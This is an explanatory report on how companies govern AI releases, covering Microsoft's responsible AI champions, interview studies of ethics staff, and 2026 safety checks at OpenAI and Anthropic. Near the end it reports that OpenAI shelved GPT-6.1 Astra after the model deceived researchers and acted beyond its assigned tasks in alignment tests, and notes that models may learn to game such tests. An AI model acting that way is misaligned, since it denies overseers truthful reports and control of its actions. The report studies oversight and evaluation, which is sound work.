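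Something similar happened with Copilot for Security, a product that helps security analysts investigate attacks. In its 2024 report, Microsoft says a champion helped the team recognise that the product might need a Sensitive Uses review, and the team submitted it early in development. Analysts sometimes have to look at offensive content or malicious code, which a consumer product would block, so the team made the product show such material when an analyst asks for it. Microsoft doesn't say whether the team would have spotted the issue without the champion.

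The restaurant assistant's engineers also write an impact assessment, which sets out the harm the product could do and how they plan to prevent it. Champions review these assessments and answer the engineers' questions.

Before launch, the team completes a much more thorough release assessment. It records how much data the assistant uses, what kind, and what the team has done about each potential harm. If the project involves generative AI or a sensitive use, specialists from the Office of Responsible AI, Security, Privacy and other teams review it. Champions can help the team prepare, for instance by pointing it to the company's standard tests. The assistant can go live once it has met every requirement and passed every review.

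The workflow tool and the impact assessment are mandatory, and employees must report any project that meets the criteria for a Sensitive Uses review. The champion is one of the reviewers, but Microsoft does not say whether a project can go ahead if its champion objects and the specialists do not.

The managers who run the process in Microsoft Digital say teams have come to see it as an extra pair of eyes. They also say it prevents delayed releases and rollbacks, but Microsoft gives no figures for either.

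### Who can stop a release

Microsoft's policy bars its teams from building or deploying AI for purposes that European Union law prohibits, such as social scoring (rating people on their behaviour).

For other products, the specialists can add requirements before launch. If they find gaps, they work out further safeguards with the product team and its leaders. The most sensitive or novel cases go to the company's most senior executives, who have the final say. A product team can also hold back its own work. For example, the team behind an assistant on Microsoft's website halts deployment if the assistant's answers fall below a set standard in automated tests.

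A champion's power is to bring a project to these people's attention. Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* describes a law-enforcement agency that wanted to use face recognition to check drivers' identities at traffic stops, speed up check-in at prisons, and verify prisoners' identities as they moved around. An employee submitted all three uses. The champion gathered the facts with the Office of Responsible AI and the sales staff, and they decided to escalate all three to a working group of experts.

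The working group declined to support the traffic stops, because the technology was not mature enough to prevent serious harm when it made mistakes. The customer then dropped that plan. The group allowed a trial of the two prison uses, provided that people stayed in control of the system and the customer trained its staff.

This was a project for one customer, so it does not show what would happen to a flagship product with a launch date. But the champion could reach people who were able to refuse, which the e-commerce company's security champions and many link nurses could not count on. Microsoft also says it has sometimes advised teams not to proceed with a project, but it does not say how often.

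### What the review counts leave out

The accounts of governance and release decisions in the 2025 and 2026 reports do not give the number of releases that reviewers changed, delayed or refused. Microsoft does publish the number of reviews and, for some years, the number of people involved.

| Date | What Microsoft counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | People working on responsible AI | Nearly 350, of whom 129 full-time |
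| End of 2023 | People working on responsible AI | Over 400, more than half of them full-time |
| 2023 | Sensitive Uses submissions | 300 |
| 2024 | Generative AI cases | More than 1,300 |
| July 2025 to June 2026 | Generative AI cases | Nearly 2,500 |
| July 2025 to June 2026 | Sensitive Uses reviews | Over 450 |

It is not quite clear what the figure of 2,500 counts. Microsoft says in one part of the 2026 report that it assessed nearly 2,500 releases, and in another that teams submitted nearly 2,500 cases for guidance, which could include projects that got advice but were never released. The rise since 2024 may also have little to do with closer scrutiny. A team can submit a new case when it upgrades the model behind an existing product or adds a language, so more frequent updates would produce more cases.

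The total doesn't measure how many products the reviews made safer. The published number would be the same whether reviewers required a real change in 5% of 2,500 cases, improving 125 products in a year, or in 0.1%, improving two or three.

It is also hard to tell how much attention each case gets. If the 140 champions of 2023 had shared nearly 2,500 cases a year equally, each would have had about 18, or one every three weeks. That seems manageable on top of a full-time job if a case takes an hour or two, but not if it takes several days. The actual load may be lighter, since Microsoft probably has more champions by now and many cases may not need one.

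Since September 2024, an internal dashboard has tracked how many groups use the workflow tool and complete their requirements. This lets Microsoft see whether teams follow the process, but a team could complete every requirement without changing its product plans.

A count of refusals would help but would be hard to interpret alone. Few refusals could mean that reviewers are lenient, or that champions prepare teams well enough that few products reach the specialists with serious faults. It would be more useful to know how many products changed, at what stage, and who asked for the change.

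Microsoft's case studies do include changes to products. Smart Impression drafts the conclusion of a radiologist's report. To meet the specialists' requirements, its team left the feature off by default and required a radiologist to approve each draft before it could enter a patient's record. The team behind Copilot Voice, which lets people talk to Microsoft's assistant, went through the same kind of review and added a check that blocks speech that differs too much from the available voices, to stop the assistant from imitating a real person.

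These are substantial safeguards, and the radiology case indicates that the specialists can impose conditions. But Microsoft chose the examples, and a radiology product would probably have needed a doctor's approval anyway. Neither account mentions a champion, so the specialists and the product teams seem to deserve the credit.

Reports from outside the company are the closest thing to a measure of outcomes. Microsoft's security response centre received over 11,000 submissions in 2025 and opened full AI safety or security cases on more than 600. It classified 13% of the cases, or about 80, as harm that came from the AI itself, and 28% as not a vulnerability. The company does not link these cases to the reviews the products had passed, so outsiders can't check whether products with a closely involved champion caused less trouble.

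### How many people do the work

Just over a third of the nearly 350 people Crampton cited in May 2023 worked on responsible AI full-time. For the others, it was a core part of a different job. The total grew by 16.6%, or about 58 people, in the second half of the year. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Boosts Responsible AI Team From 350 to 400 Personnel* (2024) reported that the additional members included both existing employees and new hires.

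The number of full-time staff rose faster than the total, from 129 to more than 200. Even if all 58 additional people were full-time, at least a dozen others must have taken full-time posts, unless Microsoft changed how it counts. The increase in full-time staff matters more than the growth in the total, because a full-time specialist has no product deadline to put first.

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, was unimpressed by the 400 figure. *Who's Actually Working on Safe AI at Microsoft?* (2024) treated the 400 people as about 300 full-time posts, compared them with an outside estimate of 7,133 AI employees at Microsoft in March 2023, and concluded that at most 4% of the AI workforce was working on responsibility. Security specialists in Black Duck's survey numbered about 1.3% of developers, so 4% is not obviously low. But responsible AI covers many more subjects than software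 security, and neither ratio measures what the specialists achieve.

### How the Ethics and Society team ended

Crampton's count of 350 people no longer included the Ethics and Society team. The main account of what happened to the team is *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, an article in the technology newsletter Platformer. It drew on current and former employees and a recording of a meeting.

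The team was largest in 2020, when it had roughly 30 members, including engineers, designers and philosophers. It helped product teams apply the Office of Responsible AI's principles. One former employee said people would read those principles and not know how they applied, so the team showed them and wrote rules where none existed. The team also designed a role-playing game, Judgment Call, in which designers imagined the harm a product could do.

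In 2022 the team looked at Bing Image Creator, which uses OpenAI technology to make pictures from written descriptions. Testers found that a prompt with an artist's name and a medium, such as painting, could produce images almost impossible to tell from the artist's own work. In a memo, the team warned that this could harm artists and Microsoft's reputation. The team suggested blocking the names of living artists and creating a marketplace that would offer an artist's work to anyone who searched for their name.

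Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before it launched the tool in a handful of countries that October. Microsoft replied that it had modified the tool before launch to address the concerns in the memo. Both could be true, since Microsoft may have made other changes. The team could find a problem and propose a solution, but it apparently could not require Microsoft to adopt it.

In the same month, Microsoft reorganised the team and left it with about seven people. John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, explained the decision at a staff meeting. In a recording of the meeting, he says the pressure from Scott and the chief executive, Satya Nadella, to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly is "very very high". One employee asked him to reconsider, citing the harm the company's products had already done to society. He refused because the pressures remained the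 same.

Montgomery also told them the team was evolving, not going away, and that more of the work would move into the product teams. Most members transferred to other parts of Microsoft, and those who stayed found it hard to carry out their plans with so few people. On 6 March 2023, Montgomery told the remaining members on a call that the company was eliminating the team as part of a round of 10,000 layoffs.

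The staff attributed this to the race to release AI products. They said they had generally tried to support product development, but that leaders had lost interest in long-term thinking as the company tried to beat its rivals. Microsoft had told investors that each percentage point of search market share it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year. One employee said that cutting the team had put both the business and people at risk.

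Microsoft replied in a statement to Platformer that over six years it had increased the number of people in its product teams and in the Office of Responsible AI who were accountable for putting its responsible AI principles into practice. Two months later, Crampton wrote that the company had moved former Ethics and Society members into user research and design teams and invested in the team behind its OpenAI service. Winding down the rest of Ethics and Society affected seven people. She called it a hard decision, guided by experience of which structures work best.

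The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Microsoft could have had more people working on responsible AI and still have lost the only group that did this particular job. The recording is the best evidence of motive because Montgomery was talking to his own staff, not the press, though he may have found it convenient to blame his superiors. But it concerns only the October cut. Nobody has published similar evidence about the March decision, which Microsoft made during much wider layoffs.

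The reasoning behind the October plan was similar to that behind safety champions, who are also supposed to work inside product teams. The people who moved may have gained influence over individual designs. They may also have become ordinary designers with a backlog of other work. Neither Platformer nor Microsoft says how much time they had for ethics after the move.

### Why the champions lasted and the team did not

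Microsoft has given only general reasons for keeping its responsible AI champions and cutting its ethics team. The explanations below are inferences from a single company, and several could be true at once.

Microsoft most likely kept the champions programme and cut the Ethics and Society team because of where each sat in the company. The champions programme had a vice president in every division and a Council led by two of Microsoft's most senior executives, who would have had to dismantle their own structure to end it. The Ethics and Society team was part of the AI organisation, under an executive with orders to ship products quickly, and was eliminated in two meetings.

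Executive support has limits, though. Scott, who co-leads the Council, was also one of the two people Montgomery named as the source of the pressure. An executive can sincerely back a champions programme and still want the next product out on time, so that backing may do more to keep the programme running than to stop a champion's advice from being overruled.

Champions also had a role in Microsoft's mandatory impact assessments, which they help teams complete and review. By contrast, no release seems to have depended on the Ethics and Society team's approval. Microsoft introduced the workflow tool in 2024, so it cannot be why the champions survived 2023, but it probably makes them harder to remove today. New laws have a similar effect, since the company now uses the tool to check products against European rules.

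Cost is a weaker explanation. Ending the champions programme would save almost nothing in salaries because champions have other jobs, whereas the Ethics and Society team was a separate group of employees. But the team's seven members made up only 0.07% of the 10,000 layoffs. Duplication is more plausible, at least from the company's point of view, because three other groups were still working on responsible AI. The staff would answer that none of those groups did the same work.

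The champions may also have lasted partly because they rarely obstructed product teams. Microsoft told them to inform decision-makers, not police them, and a company has little reason to abolish a programme that never delays a product. No published evidence shows that this is why they lasted, and the Copilot for Security case is some evidence against it. But without figures on changed or delayed releases, the programme's survival is not evidence that it works.

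At the time, Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology in Berlin, thought Microsoft's effort to spread ethics through the company was "probably not long-term stable" without the extra team at the centre (Meyer, 2023, *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*). More than three years later, the champions are still there, but so is the Office of Responsible AI, so Microsoft has never tested how the champions would manage without a central team.

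The programme's survival does not protect individual champions, because their careers may depend on managers in the division whose products they review. Microsoft says in its 2026 report that it has updated its whistleblower policy to cover concerns about AI. That lets champions report concerns without going through those managers, though doing so would take more nerve than raising a problem in a design meeting.

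## AI ethics staff without authority over the product

Microsoft's Ethics and Society team could warn about a product but apparently could not make anyone change it. Two interview studies from around the same time found that AI ethics staff at a range of companies were in much the same position.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology and consulting firms. The fieldwork took place around 2022, when companies were hiring ethicists in response to public distrust of the industry. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) draws on interviews held between February and July 2023 with 26 people at eight companies. By then companies were rushing to add generative AI to their products while laying off staff, including several of the interviewees.

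Both studies depend on what ethics staff remember and choose to tell, and these staff may be too ready to blame product teams. Some may also have kept quiet out of fear. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, many of whom declined because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers.

### Launches, metrics and reorganisations

Most of the ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed described product teams as agreeable, and one said everybody was happy to take part. Problems arose when a recommendation would require time or money.

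Product managers controlled the budget and the schedule. Testing a product for unfair treatment of some users might require new data or relabeling old data, and the ethics staff usually had no budget for either. Senior leaders set launch dates partly to beat investors' expectations. Product teams often consulted ethics staff only after training a model, when a serious objection would mean missing the launch date. A former ethics worker said that sometimes no vice president would back the ethics team if it got in the way of a launch.

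Performance targets also worked against ethics staff. Companies judged employees on figures such as revenue or monthly users, and avoided harm is much harder to count. One intern's job was to find evidence that his company would lose more money by leaving harmful activity alone than by slowing it down. He never saw evidence that strong, and without it the company kept pursuing engagement. Engineers who tried a fairness tool asked whether they needed to score 80% or 85%, and often nobody could tell them. The question was reasonable, since engineers can't plan work around a general wish for fairness.

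Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships that ethics staff relied on. The same intern had three bosses in three months and could not find out which projects colleagues had already tried. Someone who works by persuasion has to start again with each new colleague, while a manager with formal authority keeps it when the team changes. Dutch link nurses who moved to other wards during the pandemic had the same problem.

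Ali and colleagues describe the result as decoupling, a gap between what teams do and what it achieves. They expect AI ethics to be especially prone to it because outcomes are hard to measure and outsiders demand visible activity. For example, teams might carry out every fairness test and still release the product unchanged.

Some managers may not see a problem. A director at a large technology company bristled when Ali and colleagues asked whether he had ever consulted its fairness team. He said ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed, although academics had repeatedly criticised its algorithms for racial bias. The researchers also contacted ten product managers they knew at large firms. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. The sample is tiny and informal, but it suggests that some ethics teams were almost unknown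 to the people they needed to influence.

### Why measuring is easier than fixing

The ethics staff whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed could explain at length how they found and measured problems, but they knew much less about what happened next. The paper cites 12 of the 26 as having little insight into product teams' final decisions or describing ethics as just one consideration among many. At one company, ethics staff had added a fairness metric to the system for A/B tests, which show different versions of a product to different users and compare the results. Engineers could then see the metric in every test, but this didn't ensure that they acted on it.

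The difference arises because fixing a problem burdens the product team more than measuring it does. Ethics staff do most of the measuring, and the product can still launch on time. A fix takes the product team's own engineers and may delay the launch or lower the metrics its manager has to report. The invented figures below continue the pharmacy example.

| Step | Central team's time | Product team's time | Delay to launch |
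|---|---|---|---|
| Test 2,000 questions about children's doses | 10 days | Half a day | None |
| Send questions containing "child" to a pharmacist | 1 day | 1 day | None |
| Make the assistant ask for age and weight, then retest | 10 days | 30 days | Three weeks |

The product manager can agree to the tests without giving anything up. The thorough fix will definitely have a downside, which the manager's bosses will notice immediately. It would prevent wrong doses, but nobody will credit the manager for errors that never happen. The filter is tempting because it takes two days of work and looks like a solution, even though it misses a parent who writes "my son".

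Ahlawat and colleagues found several such quick fixes. One company added a list of blocked words before public demonstrations of a major product, and the list broke other systems. An applied scientist thought product teams would choose this kind of patch nine times out of ten if the ethics staff were not involved.

The same scientist's team wanted to stop a generative AI product from handling certain sensitive requests. The product team kept the feature because it considered it too exciting to lose, but accepted stricter limits elsewhere in the system. On another major launch, the scientist was told there were three months left: "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best."

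A good share of the study's most striking examples came from this scientist, so they are weaker evidence of a general pattern than examples from several people would be. But an interviewee at another company also said that some of the faults that made news after generative AI products came out were already known, and that fixing them had not been a priority.

Measuring can also take a lot of work. Some product teams kept release dates secret or did not give ethics staff proper access to the product. The applied scientist had to write programs that collected the product's answers from the outside. At several companies, the people who built a model had left, and nobody fully understood how it worked.

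Some ethics staff also thought they should not make the decision. Nine of the 26 saw their main contribution as good analysis and left the trade-offs to the product team. Even the applied scientist, who was frustrated by the compromises, thought product managers should decide. More authority would therefore not have changed every outcome, because some ethics staff might have been reluctant to use it.

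### What got changes through

The methods that interviewees found useful mostly made a fix cheaper for the product team or made it more costly to refuse.

Fixes take less work when ethics staff get involved early. Ethics staff told Ali and colleagues that they had good experiences reviewing products that were still ideas. One of them, with a background in philosophy, thought early contact would remove most of the anger about delays. In the pharmacy example, asking for a child's age and weight might add a paragraph to the first design, but it takes 30 days of work if the change is made six weeks before launch.

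Shared tools also reduce the work for product teams. Ethics staff at several of the companies that Ahlawat and colleagues studied tried out a metric or safeguard on one product, then made it available to everyone. Some built filters for harmful content that any team could plug into its product, so teams did not have to find engineers to build their own.

Other staff presented ethical problems as something the product team already cared about. One interviewee in the 2023 study rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and instead offered to help teams make a better product. Legal risk was a more persuasive argument, and ethics staff who used it in effect relied on lawyers' authority. According to one of Ahlawat's interviewees, if a single lawyer says that regulation requires a change, executives' disagreement will not stop it.

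A crisis can also give ethics staff more control for a while, because companies worry more about their reputation. This happened during elections and public unrest. One engineer's safeguard for such a period grew into a wider project on sensitive content.

Five interviewees described formal arrangements with product teams, such as a named contact, a working agreement or joint targets, and said these made the teams engage more consistently. A joint target should help because fixing an ethics problem then counts towards the product team's results instead of competing with them. More consistent engagement does not necessarily mean that more products changed.

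Some companies started with voluntary ethics reviews and later made them compulsory. At first, ethics staff had to go "banging on virtual doors" to find teams willing to take part. The voluntary period gave them time to improve the process and let product teams get used to it before senior leaders required it. At one company, the review eventually became as routine as those for privacy, security and accessibility.

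Reviewers at companies with compulsory reviews could insist on essential changes before a release, but they let teams postpone changes that would take longer. Teams then have to make the postponed changes while working to the next version's deadline. The company that gave the applied scientist three months also had well-defined release procedures, yet its ethics staff had little influence over that launch.

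Neither study compared products from teams that used these methods with products from teams that did not. Ahlawat and colleagues suggest counting how often a product update exceeds the limit on a bias metric and is approved anyway. If 40 updates exceed the limit in a year and the company approves 38 of them unchanged, the metric has little effect.

### "Minimum viable ethics"

Ahlawat and colleagues also see a drawback to these methods. If ethics staff can win only by pointing to the law, product quality or a crisis, they will mostly work on problems that fit those arguments. A product manager on an ethics team said that if a fairness problem carried no near-term legal risk and fixing it would clearly hurt the product's results, there was "virtually no way to get that work on the road today".

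An engineer at a social media company wanted to promote better local content about civic life. The product team resisted because too few people would see it to affect the team's main targets. Another interviewee's team had worked on explaining AI decisions to users until the company switched it to legal compliance. The interviewee felt the team was now doing the right thing for the business but not for the people who used its products.

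Arguments about reputation can lead to harmful fixes. A company can avoid embarrassment by blocking words that refer to particular groups of people, but then those groups disappear from the product's answers. Practitioners in many of the studies Deng and colleagues reviewed similarly said that appeals to profit tended to produce superficial compliance.

The objection is less serious when a product harms its own customers than when it harms other people. A wrong dose of medicine is both a quality problem and a legal risk, so a champion could use either argument without distorting the issue. But a person who uses a chat assistant to write threatening messages may be very satisfied with it. Rare but severe harm is also hard to present as a quality problem, because a fault that injures one user in a million barely changes an average satisfaction score.

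Ethics staff who refuse to make commercial arguments may achieve nothing, so a narrow fix can still be worth having. The danger is that a company mistakes the problems it has agreed to fix for all the problems that matter.

### Product managers also look to someone else

Ethics staff in both studies regarded product managers as the people who decide. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, a Google-funded study that first appeared in January 2025, drew on interviews with 25 product managers in the United States and a survey of 303 people in several countries. The interviewees saw themselves as guardrails who uphold standards set by senior management, not as gatekeepers who decide what to release.

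Some assumed that another team was handling ethics. One trusted that colleagues had already approved a tool, since so many teams had to look at a product before it went to market. Another said that promotions depended on shipping products, so a manager who held one back could miss a promotion.

Product managers have a reason to play down their power, since doing so makes them seem less responsible for the results. But their account fits that of ethics staff, who said that executives often set launch dates. If ethics staff leave a decision to the product manager, and the product manager assumes that senior managers or another team will deal with it, the product can go out without anyone having decided that the risk was acceptable.

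In the survey, 77% of respondents cited a lack of clarity about what responsibility means as a challenge, and 37% cited a lack of incentives. About 47% had taken steps to protect private data, 25% had audited generative AI tools, and 14% had done adversarial testing (attacking a system to find its faults). Respondents were generally more likely to have done things they could do alone. Clear incentives were significantly linked with six of the eight practices in the survey. The exceptions were protecting data and documenting how a system works, both of which people could do alone.

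These figures are weak evidence about the hardest decisions, because the list of practices did not include delaying a release or removing a feature. Only about half of the respondents called themselves product managers, and nearly a quarter worked in product marketing. People could qualify just by using a chatbot at work, so some respondents may never have built an AI product.

The paper also states that some practices were up to 14 times more likely under the right conditions. That figure is an odds ratio, not a ratio of probabilities; it was 14.44 for adversarial testing at companies with a policy on generative AI. If 5% of people at companies without a policy did such testing, an odds ratio of 14.44 would mean about 43% did at companies with one, which is less than nine times as high. The estimate is also imprecise, because only about 43 of the 303 respondents had done any adversarial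 testing. Companies that already test their systems may be more likely to write a policy, so the policy need not be the cause.

The survey seems to contradict Ahlawat and colleagues on one point, because its researchers class audits and bias tests as expensive. The likely explanation is again who provides the resources. Testing requires little from a product team when specialists do it, but a lot when the team has to find the people, tools and time itself.

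### The personal cost of objecting

If a company has no process for stopping a launch, an employee has to take it upon themselves to object. Ali and colleagues interviewed a man who had started his company's work on AI ethics and later left. He realised that if a serious problem surfaced close to a launch, he would have to be the whistleblower, with "no protections in place for me". He also thought companies were putting this pressure on people who were too junior to make such decisions.

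An employee who raises concerns can also miss out on a promotion, because managers judge people on launches and metrics. Several interviewees said that colleagues from marginalised groups faced more pressure, and some of those colleagues felt a stronger duty to speak up because they had experienced discrimination. Many interviewees mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google in 2020 made headlines.

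The strain can build up without dramatic conflict. In *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026), another interview study, AI practitioners described "ethical fatigue" from promoting fairness at companies that mainly reward output. One said, "You end up being the conscience in the room, and that gets heavy."

People who go further and report wrongdoing often suffer for it. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that whistleblowing harmed career prospects in 13 to 17 of the 30 cases (43 to 57%). Four whistleblowers received death threats. The cases involved whistleblowers in general, not AI ethics staff, and well-known cases are probably worse than average. A champion who questions a feature in a design meeting runs a much smaller risk, but one that is harder to guard against, because the law can more easily protect someone from dismissal than from a lukewarm performance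 review.

### What has changed since 2023

Companies have since made this work more formal. Deng and colleagues found that studies published from 2023 onwards describe more dedicated jobs, written policies and pre-release checks than earlier studies do. Some of the best evidence that attitudes have changed comes from Vaast, who interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They felt that people around them had come to treat AI ethics as more important.

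Priorities seem to have changed less. More than 120 of the 161 studies in the review mention that companies often prioritize other AI development over responsible AI work. This count covers 2019 to 2025, so it cannot show whether the problem is getting better, and a paper that mentions the problem once counts as much as one that documents it thoroughly. Still, the review cites studies from 2024 and 2025 in which practitioners complained about unreasonable deadlines and having far fewer staff than the teams that build the models. Leaders also continued to resist responsible AI work when it would cost money or delay a launch.

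*Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a startup where one AI governance officer translated legal requirements for the developers and pressed for attention before product launches. Most of what the company knew about governance was in the officer's head or in documents that others rarely read, so the company would have lost much of that knowledge if the officer had left.

The officer held a workshop during a two-day planning meeting that the developers were already attending, so they didn't have to set aside extra time. It helped them understand the governance requirements and see where governance and product work overlapped. Afterwards, seven of the eight participants still agreed that governance competed with product improvements for limited time and resources, and they had no more time than before to meet the requirements.

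### How far this applies to safety champions

Most of the people in the two main studies were dedicated ethics staff rather than product-team members with a part-time safety role. Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed 21 full-time employees and five contractors or volunteers. The findings therefore apply to champions only where their job is similar to that of dedicated ethics staff.

Safety champions should face almost the same conflict over fixes as ethics specialists do. A three-week delay disrupts a product team just as much whoever asks for it, and a champion usually has no more authority to require it than a specialist does. Colleagues may trust a champion more, but they still have the same launch date to meet.

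A champion has better access, though. As a member of the team, a champion normally hears about designs early, knows the release date and can use the unfinished product. That would solve some of the problems ethics staff described.

Measuring is probably harder for champions than for specialists, because champions have fewer hours and less training, and every hour they spend on tests comes out of the product team's time. Champions may therefore do best if they spot problems early and leave most of the testing to a central safety team. None of these studies tested that division of work.

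Champions could face more or less personal risk than full-time ethicists. A champion who objects to a launch may be objecting to the plans of the manager who decides their pay. But if the company loses interest in safety, a champion still has their main job, while a full-time ethicist may lose theirs.

*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) offers the closest evidence on part-time staff. It draws on interviews in late 2019 with 26 people from 19 organisations. Eleven of them did responsible AI work as volunteers outside their official jobs, and many of these volunteers had trouble fitting the work into their performance reviews. One volunteer, a data scientist, had ethical concerns but found it hard to communicate them between the managers and the responsible AI team, and said that more senior people made the decisions.

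Some volunteers investigated possible bias in models that were about to go into use, sometimes at risk to their careers, and in several cases their findings led the organisation to set up a full-time team. But one of Ahlawat's interviewees worked at a company that had laid off a senior full-time ethics employee, then informally asked the interviewee to continue some of the work with volunteers.

These 2019 interviews are old, and the volunteers had less support than a properly appointed champion should get. When Rakova and colleagues presented early findings at a workshop, several groups of participants said an organisation should first ask whether an AI system is appropriate at all, and stop work if it is not. They recommended giving people at many levels, from individual employees to the board, a veto that nobody could overrule.

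## Safety checks that can hold back an AI release

A veto like the one Rakova's workshop participants wanted would let someone stop a release without persuading the product manager. In 2026, AI companies and governments introduced several safety checks that do not depend on persuading a product team, though few include the power to stop a release.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. The model was supposed to be much better than GPT-6 Astra, especially at handling tasks without human help. On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release the model, as Ray reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

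OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). In those tests, the model tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and did things beyond its assigned tasks, according to a summary of Wall Street Journal reporting (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

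Outsiders can't tell from Jain's explanation how strict the standard was. OpenAI may have set a limit in advance, such as one deceptive answer per 1,000 test tasks, and found that the model exceeded it. Or its leaders may have looked at a mixture of results and felt uneasy. A fixed limit would still apply next time, whereas leaders relying on their own judgement could decide differently under more commercial pressure.

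It is also unclear who made the decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks, an internal safety group made recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate made the final decision, and the board could reverse it. If the same arrangement applied to Astra, the safety staff supplied the evidence and chief executive Sam Altman, or someone he chose, held back the model. Safety staff in that position have more influence than most champions but cannot veto a release.

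The circumstances probably made it easier to say no. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more GPT-6 models the week before, so it already had new products to sell. Safety was also getting unusual attention. Three days before the announcement, Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing part of their training after a wave of model misbehavior. Ethics staff had told Ahlawat and colleagues that a crisis gives them more control for a while.

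The delay was fairly short, since OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. That month the company said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. Even so, it gave up the planned launch of a major product because of test results. None of the link nurses, security champions or ethics staff in the earlier studies could have required such a decision.

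A failed alignment test is better evidence than a passed one. Cotra points out that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and that training may simply teach models to do well on the tests. Astra's poor results were a good reason to hold it back, but good results from its successor would not prove the successor safe.

Such tests also don't cover every product built on a model. A model could pass all of OpenAI's alignment tests and still, as the pharmacy chain's assistant, give a parent the adult dose for a child, because that error depends partly on what the assistant asks before it answers.

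### What Anthropic's embedded evaluators can do

On 18 September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will test models and their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes embedded evaluators as outsiders who work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. They can observe a model during training, follow decisions about how Anthropic builds and deploys it, and talk to staff directly. They can also check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents.

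The powers Anthropic lists for the evaluators do not include a right to delay a release, and the company says the safety of its models remains its own responsibility. It has not settled whom the evaluators report to, and it says there are no standards yet for what they should see or how they should report their findings.

Anthropic pays Accenture directly, although it says the money should come from pooled or government funding, neither of which exists yet for this purpose. Stanciuc (2026) adds in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years.

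This fits poorly with Anthropic's own definition of independence. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published four weeks later, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is big enough to survive without Anthropic's money, but the people doing the evaluations may well need the contract, much as a champion needs a good review from the product manager.

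The October update also announced that Anthropic had begun giving employee-like access to METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. The terms differ a good deal between evaluators. The table is based on a detailed account in Japanese by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

| Level | What the evaluator sees | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whatever Anthropic thinks a narrow study needs | Only what Anthropic approves |
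| 2 | More than at level 1 | Its findings without approval, though Anthropic can remove certain kinds of information |
| 3 (METR) | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk team sees | The same as at level 2 |

In October, METR was the only evaluator at level 3. Anthropic's other partners were at an early stage, with less access and weaker rights to publish, so Accenture apparently did not yet have the employee-like access that Anthropic described when it announced the partnership.

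Six METR employees have company computers and desks at Anthropic. They cannot see customer data or legally privileged material, and they need special approval to see how the models are built internally. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment. The company can't block METR's conclusions, but it makes the final decision on which information is too sensitive to publish. METR can say publicly whether it got the access it was promised.

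METR's autumn reviews give some idea of what outsiders can achieve, although not all of them were done under the new terms. In August, Anthropic reported that the risk of catastrophic harm from misbehaving models was low. METR agreed in a review published on 20 October, but thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause it, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards. It also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have reliably detected a high risk. As 春夏冬 explains, Anthropic had the right to block the review or cut any part of it, but did neither.

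Anthropic made heavier use of its right to redact in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Anthropic may well be right, but the redactions mean that readers have to take METR's reasoning partly on trust.

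These reviews came too late to affect the decisions they examined. On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had 16 weeks earlier, on 15 July, posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed one of the company's early-warning thresholds. Evaluators who now work inside the company could raise such a disagreement much sooner, though Anthropic would still decide how to respond.

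Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to the company to be a real check, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It also works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. A month after Gyges published this, Anthropic set out METR's rights. Those rights weaken the argument slightly, since Anthropic can no longer quietly suppress an unwelcome conclusion, but the arrangement is still voluntary.

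In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes legislation that would include embedded evaluators along with required risk assessments, testing and audits.

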